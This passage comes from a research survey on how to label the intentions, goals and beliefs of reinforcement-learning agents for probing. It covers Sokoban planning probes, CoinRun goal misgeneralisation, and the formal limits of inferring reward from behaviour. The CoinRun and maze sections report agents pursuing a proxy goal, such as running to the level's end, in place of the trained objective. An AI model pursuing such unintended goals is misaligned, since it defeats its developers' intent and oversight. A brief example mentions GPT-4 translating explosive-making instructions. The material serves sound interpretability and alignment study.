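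They also probed versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans the probes could read well were the ones that solved more puzzles when they had extra time.

### Redirecting the agent

To find out whether these representations guide the agent, Bush and colleagues tried to make it follow a worse plan than its own. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 25 in which it can push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. They rotated and mirrored each level to get 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

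The intervention adds a probe's weights for a class to the activations of a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short way, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the square where the long way begins. They added the "never" weights at every step, but stopped adding the direction weights once the agent had walked onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long way. For comparison, they did the same with randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

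| Layer | Agent path, trained probe | Agent path, random probe | Box path, trained probe | Box path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their results varied so much that at least one of the five random probes at each layer must have worked in more than half of the levels. Almost any disturbance along the short path can probably divert the agent sometimes. The result for boxes in the third layer is therefore the most convincing, because random probes almost never worked in that case, and the result for boxes in the first layer is the least convincing.

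A habit can't explain these results, because the agent took a route it would not normally take. A forecast that plays no part in choosing moves can't explain them either, because changing it would have left the agent on the short route.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a second agent of the same design with a stricter method. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change to the activations h that would bring the output of a probe with weights p up to a chosen level α:

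h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

They then checked whether the agent made the move they had written in. The average effect covers all the moves they tried. For the best-case effect, they tried all three alternatives to the agent's own choice and counted a success if any worked. They did this because the agent would not push a box somewhere it would obviously get stuck.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
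|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe could tell fairly well which box the agent would move next, but changing the activations along the probe's direction had almost no effect. The low figures for the agent's own direction don't necessarily contradict those of Bush and colleagues, because the two tests differ. In the levels with two agent paths, the agent is only walking towards the boxes, while in ordinary play it spends much of its time pushing them. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good ways of walking to a box, the probe for the agent's direction controlled which one the agent took. They conclude that the network mainly plans the movements of the boxes and falls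 back on a plan for the agent's movements when the plan for the boxes doesn't determine what to do.

### Where the network stores its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the internals of the 2024 network and found that reading the plan doesn't require a probe. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. Of the 96 channels, they classed 59 as path channels. Most of these stand for a single direction. If a "right" channel for boxes is high on some square, the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square.

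They tested the classification by repeatedly erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased.

Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a different move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when the box probe was used to make the change. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes captured a representation that predicts the behaviour but doesn't cause it, because the probes also included channels that tend to vary with the plan. That is a fair description of the probe for the agent's movements, but for boxes the gap is within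 the margin of error. Using the box probe redirected the agent about four times out of five, so it captured something causal, even if it also included some irrelevant channels.

Labels from later behaviour were still needed after this discovery too. Taufeeque and colleagues first sorted the channels by looking at them, then checked the result by measuring how well each channel predicted movements at various numbers of steps ahead. They used the same measure to label channels automatically in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

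They also found that the network stores planned pushes that the labels of Bush and colleagues leave out. Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The label for that square records only the next push, but the network already holds the later one in a separate set of long-term channels and moves it to the short-term channels after the first box has passed. A probe trained only on the next push would treat the later one as noise.

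### When later behaviour gives the wrong label

An agent can form a plan and drop it before acting on it. Bush and colleagues describe a level in which the agent at first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and over the next few ticks the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. Those first ticks are labelled with the longer route because the agent took it, so a probe that correctly reads the first plan is scored as wrong. Partly for this reason, in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of their training data.

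Bush and colleagues suspect that many of their probes' errors are plans the agent considered before settling on its final one. The errors nearly always disappear at later steps, and an unbroken line of arrows from a box to a target is unlikely to arise by chance. But if researchers can explain any error this way, they can never find the probe wrong. A stricter test would be to strengthen the supposed plan in the activations as soon as it appears and see whether the agent then carries it out.

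An agent may abandon a plan even after it has begun to follow it. On an almost empty board, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for four steps. The agent pushed the box along that route, then switched to a simpler one when the intervention stopped. A label taken from the end of the episode would describe the first four steps incorrectly. Using only the next move as the label would avoid this error, but would miss anything the agent was planning further ahead.

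Accidents are rarely a problem in Sokoban, because every move has the effect the rules prescribe. They matter more for robots. Suppose a robot tries to lift a cup in 200 recorded runs. The cup is dry in 100 runs, and the robot lifts it every time. It is wet in the other 100, and the robot drops it in 60 of those. The label "the robot lifted the cup" is therefore positive in 140 runs. A probe that reads the intention perfectly predicts a lift every time and is right in 70% of runs. A probe that predicts a lift only when the cup is dry is right in 80% of runs (all 100 dry runs and 60 of the wet ones). Training would therefore favour the second probe, which has learned to detect wet cups.

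More data would not help, because the accidents depend on something the probe can detect. It would be better to label the attempt, for example by whether the gripper closed around the cup and began to rise. Someone has to decide which movements count as an attempt, and a slip early in the movement could still produce the wrong label.

Side effects are harder still. An agent that pushes a box out of a passage both moves the box and opens the passage, so the two effects get the same labels and the same probe, like "check" and "queen lost" in the chess example. The agent may have needed the passage open, or it may only have needed the box at its target. The activations may represent both effects, since an agent that predicts the consequences of its moves will also foresee effects it has no use for. To tell which effect the agent intended, someone has to change the environment so that one can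 occur without the other and watch what the agent does.

Causal intervention only partly helps here. If changing the agent's representation of an effect doesn't change its behaviour, the agent is probably not aiming at that effect. But if the behaviour does change, the agent could still have been trying to avoid the effect rather than cause it.

Later behaviour can also suggest an intention for which a probe finds little evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the beginning of a level, although every step costs it some reward. Making the agent wait six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the circles that began in the first five steps. The agent therefore appears to circle to gain time for planning, and a researcher might label these steps as an intention to stall. However, a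 probe for whether the agent was in a circle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". Taufeeque and colleagues infer that the network does not represent this. A linear probe could have missed it, but the agent may circle simply because no plan is strong enough to determine a move.

### Whether training erases the intended outcome

All these methods assume that a trained agent still contains the information about what it is aiming at. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that for a large class of agents it doesn't. They define the intended outcome as the future states that the agent expects to follow from an action and that lead it to prefer the action. Their proof concerns agents that choose by Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then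 carries on as usual:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

In their example, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. The first move earns nothing. The second earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. With γ = 1, an agent that has learned the correct values gives both first moves a Q-value of 2. The value of the starting state is also 2, and nobody can tell from this number whether the agent expects to finish at the top or the bottom. Yau and colleagues conclude that whenever an environment has more than one best course of action, no method applied after training can be guaranteed to recover the intended outcome.

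The same ambiguity can arise without a tie between two actions. An action with a Q-value of 2 might lead to a guaranteed reward of 2, or to an equal chance of 4 or 0. The Q-value averages total reward over the futures the agent expects, weighted by their probability, and many different sets of futures have the same average.

Yau and colleagues therefore propose to record the expected futures during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a belief map H(s, a), a table with one entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry holds the number of times the agent expects to pass through that combination, with distant visits counting less. Whenever training changes a Q-value, it also changes the belief map by the same kind of rule:

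H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there. If H and Q both start at zero, the Q-value always equals the sum of the belief map's entries, each multiplied by its reward. In the example, the maps for the two first moves both add up to 2, but one has its final entry at the top and the other at the bottom. This equality is guaranteed for agents that store their values in a table. For neural networks, Yau and colleagues train a second network to approximate the map, and the equality is not guaranteed.

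A belief map contains every state the agent expects to pass through, including side effects, so it still isn't quite a record of intentions. The rewards show which of these states are valuable to the agent, but a step that is necessary for reaching a reward may have no reward itself, and then the rewards don't distinguish it from a side effect.

The proof also assumes limits on what someone may inspect. Yau and colleagues explicitly leave aside the internal computations that produce the Q-values, and their argument is about reading a single value. Someone with the full table and the rules of the environment could infer more. After a first move up, the Q-values of 2 and 1 show that the agent will go up again, so seeing the first move is enough to predict the second. Yau and colleagues reply that this kind of forward simulation shows what the agent will do, not what it learned to expect. They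 trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map put too much weight on going over 21 after another card, which explained why it stopped drawing cards so early. Labels taken from later behaviour would have the same weakness, because they record what happened and not what the agent expected.

The proof does not apply to the Sokoban results because the probes read activations instead of values. Each layer of Bush and colleagues' agent holds 2,048 numbers about the board (32 for each of 64 squares), and two plans with the same value can leave different patterns in them. Taufeeque and colleagues found such a case in 2025 when they built a level in which a box could reach its target by moving either down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes are equally long and earn the same reward, so their values could not be used to tell them apart. At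 first, both routes were visible in the path channels with similar strength. The slightly stronger one then suppressed the other within about two steps, and from that point the activations showed which route the agent would take. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which the routes inhibit each other, both stayed active.

So for the first few ticks the agent had no single intended route, although a label based on its later behaviour would have assigned it one. Once the network had settled, it contained information about the intended route that someone could read after training. The claim that no method can recover intended outcomes after training is therefore too broad if it includes methods that look inside the network.

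The proof still applies fully to an agent that consists only of a table of values, since it has no activations to probe. For neural networks, the proof leaves open whether a given network stores a plan in a readable form. The Sokoban agents are unusually convenient to probe because their memory has the same layout as the board, so each label belongs to a known place in the network. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary image-processing network, and in an agent of the original design that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

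## Labelling goals from behaviour in altered environments

A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues across many situations, changing its actions when the route to that outcome changes. An intention may last only a few moves, like a Sokoban agent's plan to push a certain box down a certain corridor. If a wall blocks the corridor, the agent drops the plan but still tries to get the box onto a target. A single episode can therefore be enough to label an intention, but labelling a goal requires comparing episodes where the usual route works with episodes where it doesn't.

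Training only strengthens behaviour that led to reward, and agents with different goals can behave identically in the training environment. Developers therefore can't reliably label an agent's goal from its training reward alone, even though they wrote the rule that gives the reward.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco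 and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their abilities in the new levels but used them for something other than the training reward.

In the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" give the same label to every episode, just as "check" and "queen lost" did in the chess example. Only levels with the coin away from the end can separate the two.

Even when the coin is moved, counting how often an agent gets it gives the wrong answer about the agent's goal. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small lead may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. A goal label therefore has to take into account how often the outcome would happen without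 the agent pursuing it.

A little variety in training changes what agents learn. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent went for coins wherever they were.

"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous, because the coin had always been next to a wall. Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The goal would therefore be labelled "go right" based on the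 moves, but "get to the wall" based on the critic's estimates. The coin had no discernible effect on the estimates.

An agent that misses the coin might also simply have lost its way. To separate a wrong goal from a lost ability, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and multiplies the prior probability of each goal, η(R), by the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path. The second does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules for moving that aren't directed at any goal. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the target used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 if an agent produced it and 30 if a device did. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, so this path was clearly goal-directed. For a policy that had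 memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the figures were 72 for an agent and 69 for a device, which slightly favours the device. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

### Building levels that separate two goals

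Moving the coin was an obvious test because the researchers already suspected what the agents had learned. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such tests in general and have a program search for them. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal R is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal R̃ is to reach the corner. Write V^R(π; θ) for the total reward, with later rewards counting less, that policy π can expect in level θ under goal R. A level can't separate the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

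argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than a fixed amount C below the best possible score on the true goal.

Distinguishing levels are easy to miss when they are rare. Suppose that they make up 1% of the training levels, and that a mouse that always heads for the corner loses 0.8 points on each of them. Averaged over all levels, it loses only 0.008 points. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can end with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let an adversary choose the levels. The adversary looks for the greatest regret, which is the difference between the best possible result and the agent's own:

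G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the average loss would rise from 0.008 to 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best result on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current versions of this method were more robust than training on random levels, but some agents still learned the proxy.

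This work is meant to improve training, but the same search could find test levels for labelling an agent that is already trained. Labelling would need a stricter definition of a distinguishing level, under which no policy is best for both goals. Under the current definition, a level counts as distinguishing even if two equally short routes lead to the corner and one of them passes the cheese, so a corner-seeking mouse may happen to take the route with the cheese. High regret on a level also shows only that the agent isn't pursuing the cheese effectively, and someone still has to work out what it is pursuing instead.

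### Outcomes as reasons for acting

Altering the environment can also show which outcomes an agent intended and which were side effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base a definition of intention on this idea and develop it in three steps.

They first define intention for a single outcome. An agent intended outcome o with action a if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause o. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

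This version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose that a CoinRun agent values the coin and the end of the level at 4 points each and loses 3 points by running. Running is then worth 5 and standing still is worth 0. If the coin is guaranteed, standing still is worth 4, so the agent keeps running, and this version wrongly implies that the coin was no part of its reason. If both outcomes are guaranteed, standing still is worth 8 and the agent has no reason to run. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, provided that no smaller set would be enough to change the agent's choice, a condition that excludes side effects. The agent intended every outcome in such a set, so here it intended both.

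Their last step deals with luck. If a coin drops onto the agent in some levels whatever it does, the agent did not intend to get the coin in those levels, although it may have done so in others. The set of situations also has to be as small as possible. In full, if U is the agent's utility, π its policy and π̂ an alternative policy, the condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed, in the situations W, to what π would have caused]

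where no smaller Y or W would do.

The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. For the Sokoban agent that clears a passage by pushing a box, the test is whether it still pushes the box when the passage is already open.

Checking the inequality requires the agent's utilities and its own model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is fixed. The set of outcomes and situations must again be minimal. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally after every possible change to its environment and switches policy only when it strictly gains.

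The behavioural version gives the expected answers in CoinRun. The standard agent still runs to the end when the coin is directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions stops heading for the end, so they conclude that it did. They add that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible, and that without this check the test shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason. The agent that values both the coin and the end would also keep running to the end, and so would fail the test.

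The coin's position also matters, because an agent on its way to the end will run into a coin directly in front of it. A coin on a side ledge would be a clearer test. A change in behaviour can also have a cause unrelated to the goal being tested. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. But GPT-4 probably refused because the addition made the request look more dangerous. A game-playing network might also change course because the altered level differs from those it was trained on.

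### Beliefs, desires and actions

An agent that runs past a coin may not want it, or may not have recognised it. Langosco and colleagues themselves mention that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might fail to recognise it elsewhere. Behaviour depends on what an agent wants and on what it takes to be true, so neither can be read from behaviour alone. A standard way to write this is that the agent chooses the action a with the highest

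Σ_o P(o | a) U(o)

where P(o | a) is how likely the agent thinks outcome o is after action a, and U(o) is how much it values that outcome. Belief, desire and action form a triad in which any two constrain the third.

Take an invented agent that chooses between two doors, one of which hides a coin. The left door is further away and costs 0.2 points more to reach. The agent values the coin at v, thinks that it is behind the left door with probability p, and goes left. This choice means that

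pv − 0.2 ≥ (1 − p)v

If the agent goes left, knowing either v or p gives only a range for the other. If v is 1, p must be at least 0.6, and if p is 0.8, v must be at least 1/3. If neither is known, an observer can infer almost nothing about them from the action, because an agent that wants to avoid the coin (v = −1) and thinks it is probably behind the right door (p = 0.2) also goes left. If both are known and satisfy the inequality, an observer can predict that the agent will go left.

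A probe can help by estimating what the agent believes about its environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through a grid towards a target. They decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations, including its own position and the target's, and worked out the best moves on that map. They found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the target.

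The figure is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong move can match the decoded map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves are usually equally good, while in a maze without loops only one is. The figure was indeed much higher on nearly open grids (88.4%) than in mazes (37.4%). Overall, slightly fewer of the agent's moves were right on the decoded map than on the real grid, perhaps because the decoded map was blurred. Arghal and colleagues also could not reliably change the agent's moves by altering its activations. Still, the method would work without language and would be useful in CoinRun. If a probe could decode the moved coin's position from the agent's activations, and the agent still ran past the coin, it would be less likely that the agent had failed to notice it.

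### How many goals fit one behaviour

The triad takes for granted that an agent chooses the action it expects to be best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what remains without that assumption. They describe an agent, in their case a human, by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour with whatever biases the agent has. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They then show that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. In particular, for any planner p there is an opposite planner −p, which does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Hence

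(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The CoinRun agent could be a competent agent that values going right, a perverse one that hates going right and always does what it likes least, or a device that runs right whatever its reward is. All three would make the same moves in every level, so moving the coin can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, so more observations would add nothing.

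Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not identify its reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, so this absurd explanation is among the shortest. A realistic description of someone's wishes and biases is probably longer. The opposite pair (−p, −R) is about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. These results depend partly on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them semi-formal. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot come from observing behaviour.

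Some such assumptions are easier to defend for trained agents than for people. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to more reward more likely, so a perverse planner with the opposite reward would be strange. We know this from how the agent was trained, not from its behaviour. It is a reason to expect the agent to pursue something competently, but as CoinRun shows, it doesn't determine what the agent pursues.

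If we assume the agent is optimal, carefully chosen environments can reveal a great deal about its reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons why a reward function remains unknown. The first is that the units of reward are arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes which behaviour is best, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states describe the same preferences. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The second reason is that a given environment may not force the agent to reveal its preferences, and experiments can remove this ambiguity.

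Suppose a coin is worth 1 to an agent, an empty corner is worth 0, and touching the wall is worth an unknown x between 0 and 1. To find x, the experimenter builds a level in which one action leads to the wall, and another leads to the coin with probability q and to the corner otherwise. An optimal agent prefers the wall if x is greater than q. With q = 0.5, its choice halves the range of possible values. Each later level sets q to the middle of the remaining range, and after ten levels x is known to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can choose any rules for how actions lead from state to state, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments recovers the whole reward function, up to the choice of units. If the experimenter can only choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy, but some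 ambiguity may remain.

The assumptions are strong, since the agent must act optimally in every environment, its reward must stay the same, and the experimenter must be able to build the required environments and observe the agent in them. A CoinRun agent has never encountered a level in which an action works only half the time, so it may behave badly there for reasons unrelated to its goal. Making a test level more different from the training levels may separate two goals better, but it also makes it less certain that the agent can still pursue either of them.

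Researchers usually fix a short list of candidate goals. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, inferred the goals of rats that chose between two wells of sugar water after smelling an odour. They described a goal with three weights, which represented preferences for large over small amounts, short over long delays, and the right well over the left. The weights fitted to the rats' choices favoured larger and faster rewards more strongly than the weights fitted to random choices did. But the procedure can only return a mixture of these three preferences, so it would miss a preference for variety.

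### Agents with goals set by design

Researchers could also avoid inferring goals by training agents to pursue chosen goals and using those goals as labels. Training agents with different goals would give a probe more than one label to learn from. If an agent has only one goal, all its activations get the same label, so a probe can't learn to distinguish that goal from others.

The obvious method is to train one agent to get coins and another to reach the end, then train a probe to tell their activations apart, but this has two flaws. First, the label records the reward each agent was trained on, not the goal it learned, so each agent still has to pass a test with the coins moved. Second, separately trained networks arrange their activations differently, so the probe may only learn to identify the network. Avoiding this would require many agents of each kind, and there may be no direction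 that means the same thing in all of them. A single agent that takes its goal as an input avoids the second flaw, but then the label is already in the input, as it is for robots that follow written instructions.

A more useful case is a single network that pursues different targets in different situations. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes, varying the size of the region in the top-right corner where the cheese could lie. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analysed the one trained with a 5-by-5-square region. The network was run in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, such as the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it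 would reach the cheese. The choice was therefore not random, and any single goal label for this network would be wrong in many mazes.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move where the routes split in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

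Mini and colleagues then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. The control was only partial. They measured it by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to a square. In small mazes without cheese, this score averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest targets.

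This is a causal intervention on something that looks like a goal, and it needed no label from later behaviour because the position of the cheese is a fact about the maze. But the triad allows two readings, since the edit may have changed where the agent wanted to go or made the network register cheese where there was none. Other experiments by Mini and colleagues favour the second reading. When they subtracted from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes, the agent was less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if it could not see it. Adding this difference a second time did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. The channels therefore seem to hold the position of a target, while the tendency to go there lies elsewhere in the network.

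### Goals outside the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an agent contains anything for such a probe to find. They argue that a goal depends partly on the environment, so a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it represents only something yellow. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, can also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. Goals have no natural level of detail either, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They cite research on real mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task instead of the goal itself. On their view, a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of it.

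Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment on up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. They used a second classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing an agent's activations. As they note, different networks can do the same thing with very different weights, but a probe for a single agent compares activations that all come from the same weights. They also acknowledge that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the task.

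Arghal and colleagues reply to this scepticism by using behaviour and activations together. Behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent that has no goal from one that pursues a goal with a wrong map, but decoding the map from the agent's activations can at least help. The maze network is a stronger counterexample, because Mini and colleagues found a target represented inside it and partly controlled the agent by moving that target. This doesn't prove that every agent has such a target. The CoinRun agent that always moves right may have only a habit of going right, with no target position to find or move.

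The point about yellow cheese still holds, but an altered environment can test it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to it than shape. An observer could then ask whether it wanted that exact yellow, or a gem at all, but would need another level to test each question. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such questions have no natural end. A goal label, such as "yellow rather than line-shaped", is therefore always relative to the alternatives tested, and a probe trained on it can't be more specific than the label.

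## Labelling beliefs when the agent is wrong or knows more than its observers

A belief is what the agent takes to be true, and it can be mistaken, as when an agent runs past a coin it has not noticed. Researchers usually train a probe for something like the coin's position using the true positions as labels. If the agent's beliefs match those labels in every example, nobody can tell whether the probe reads the agent's belief or the true position. The data therefore have to include examples in which the agent is wrong or unsure.

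### Trials with an unseen change

In a hypothetical experiment, a simulated robot watches a cube go into the left or right drawer of a desk and later has to fetch it. In 50 of 1,000 trials, the cube moves to the other drawer while a cover blocks the robot's camera. The state label is the drawer that holds the cube, and the belief label is the drawer where the robot last saw it. The table shows how three possible probes score against the belief labels.

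| What the probe reads | All 1,000 trials | 950 trials without a move | 50 trials with an unseen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cube is | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Where the robot last saw the cube | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Where the robot last saw the cube, with 6% random errors | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A probe that reads the true location scores 95% overall, which would look like a success and is higher than the score of a probe that reads the agent's belief with a few errors. Only the 50 trials with an unseen move distinguish the two probes, so researchers need to report the scores on those trials separately. They would also want more than 50 such trials, because a score of 94% on so few is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

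A probe can only read the true location here if something about the move reaches the activations. Perhaps the drawer casts a slightly different shadow afterwards, and the early layers register it although the robot still goes to the wrong drawer. Without any such trace, the true location is out of reach. A definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, makes this clear. On their account, a network contains a model of the world if a simple function g of its activations returns the right facts:

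φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is the world, α(w) is what the network observes of it, f₁ is the network's layers up to the probe g, and φ(w) is the fact that the probe should return. If two trials look identical to the robot but the cube has moved in only one of them, α(w) is the same in both while φ(w) differs. The probe then receives the same input both times, so no g can be correct in both trials. A probe trained on the true locations could do no better than return the drawer where the robot last saw the cube, which would match the belief labels.

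The danger is greater when the robot sees the move while its partner is looking away, and researchers want to know what the partner believes. The robot's activations probably contain the true location and perhaps also the partner's outdated belief. In 950 of the 1,000 trials, the true location and the partner's belief have the same label.

Trials with unseen moves also can't distinguish the robot's belief from the cube's starting location, because the drawer where the robot last saw the cube is always the drawer where it started. Adding trials in which the robot watches the move separates the two, since the robot then last saw the cube in the new drawer. In other trials, the cover should come down without anything moving. Otherwise a probe could get the unseen moves right by reading the cube's true location and reversing it whenever the cover appears.

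Even these labels describe only what the robot had a chance to learn, and it may have forgotten. If the robot wants the cube, the drawer it opens is a useful check on the label, since its goal and action together narrow down where it believes the cube is.

### Labels from the exact posterior

"Left" and "right" also leave out how sure the agent should be. If the cube moved unseen in 5% of the robot's training trials too, a robot that has learned this should consider the last drawer only 95% likely to be the right one. The Bayesian posterior turns this into an exact label. It is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. If b(s) is the probability of state s before the agent takes action a and receives observation o′, the probability of each state s′ afterwards is

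b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

T gives the probability that one state follows another, O gives the probability of an observation in a given state, and N is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

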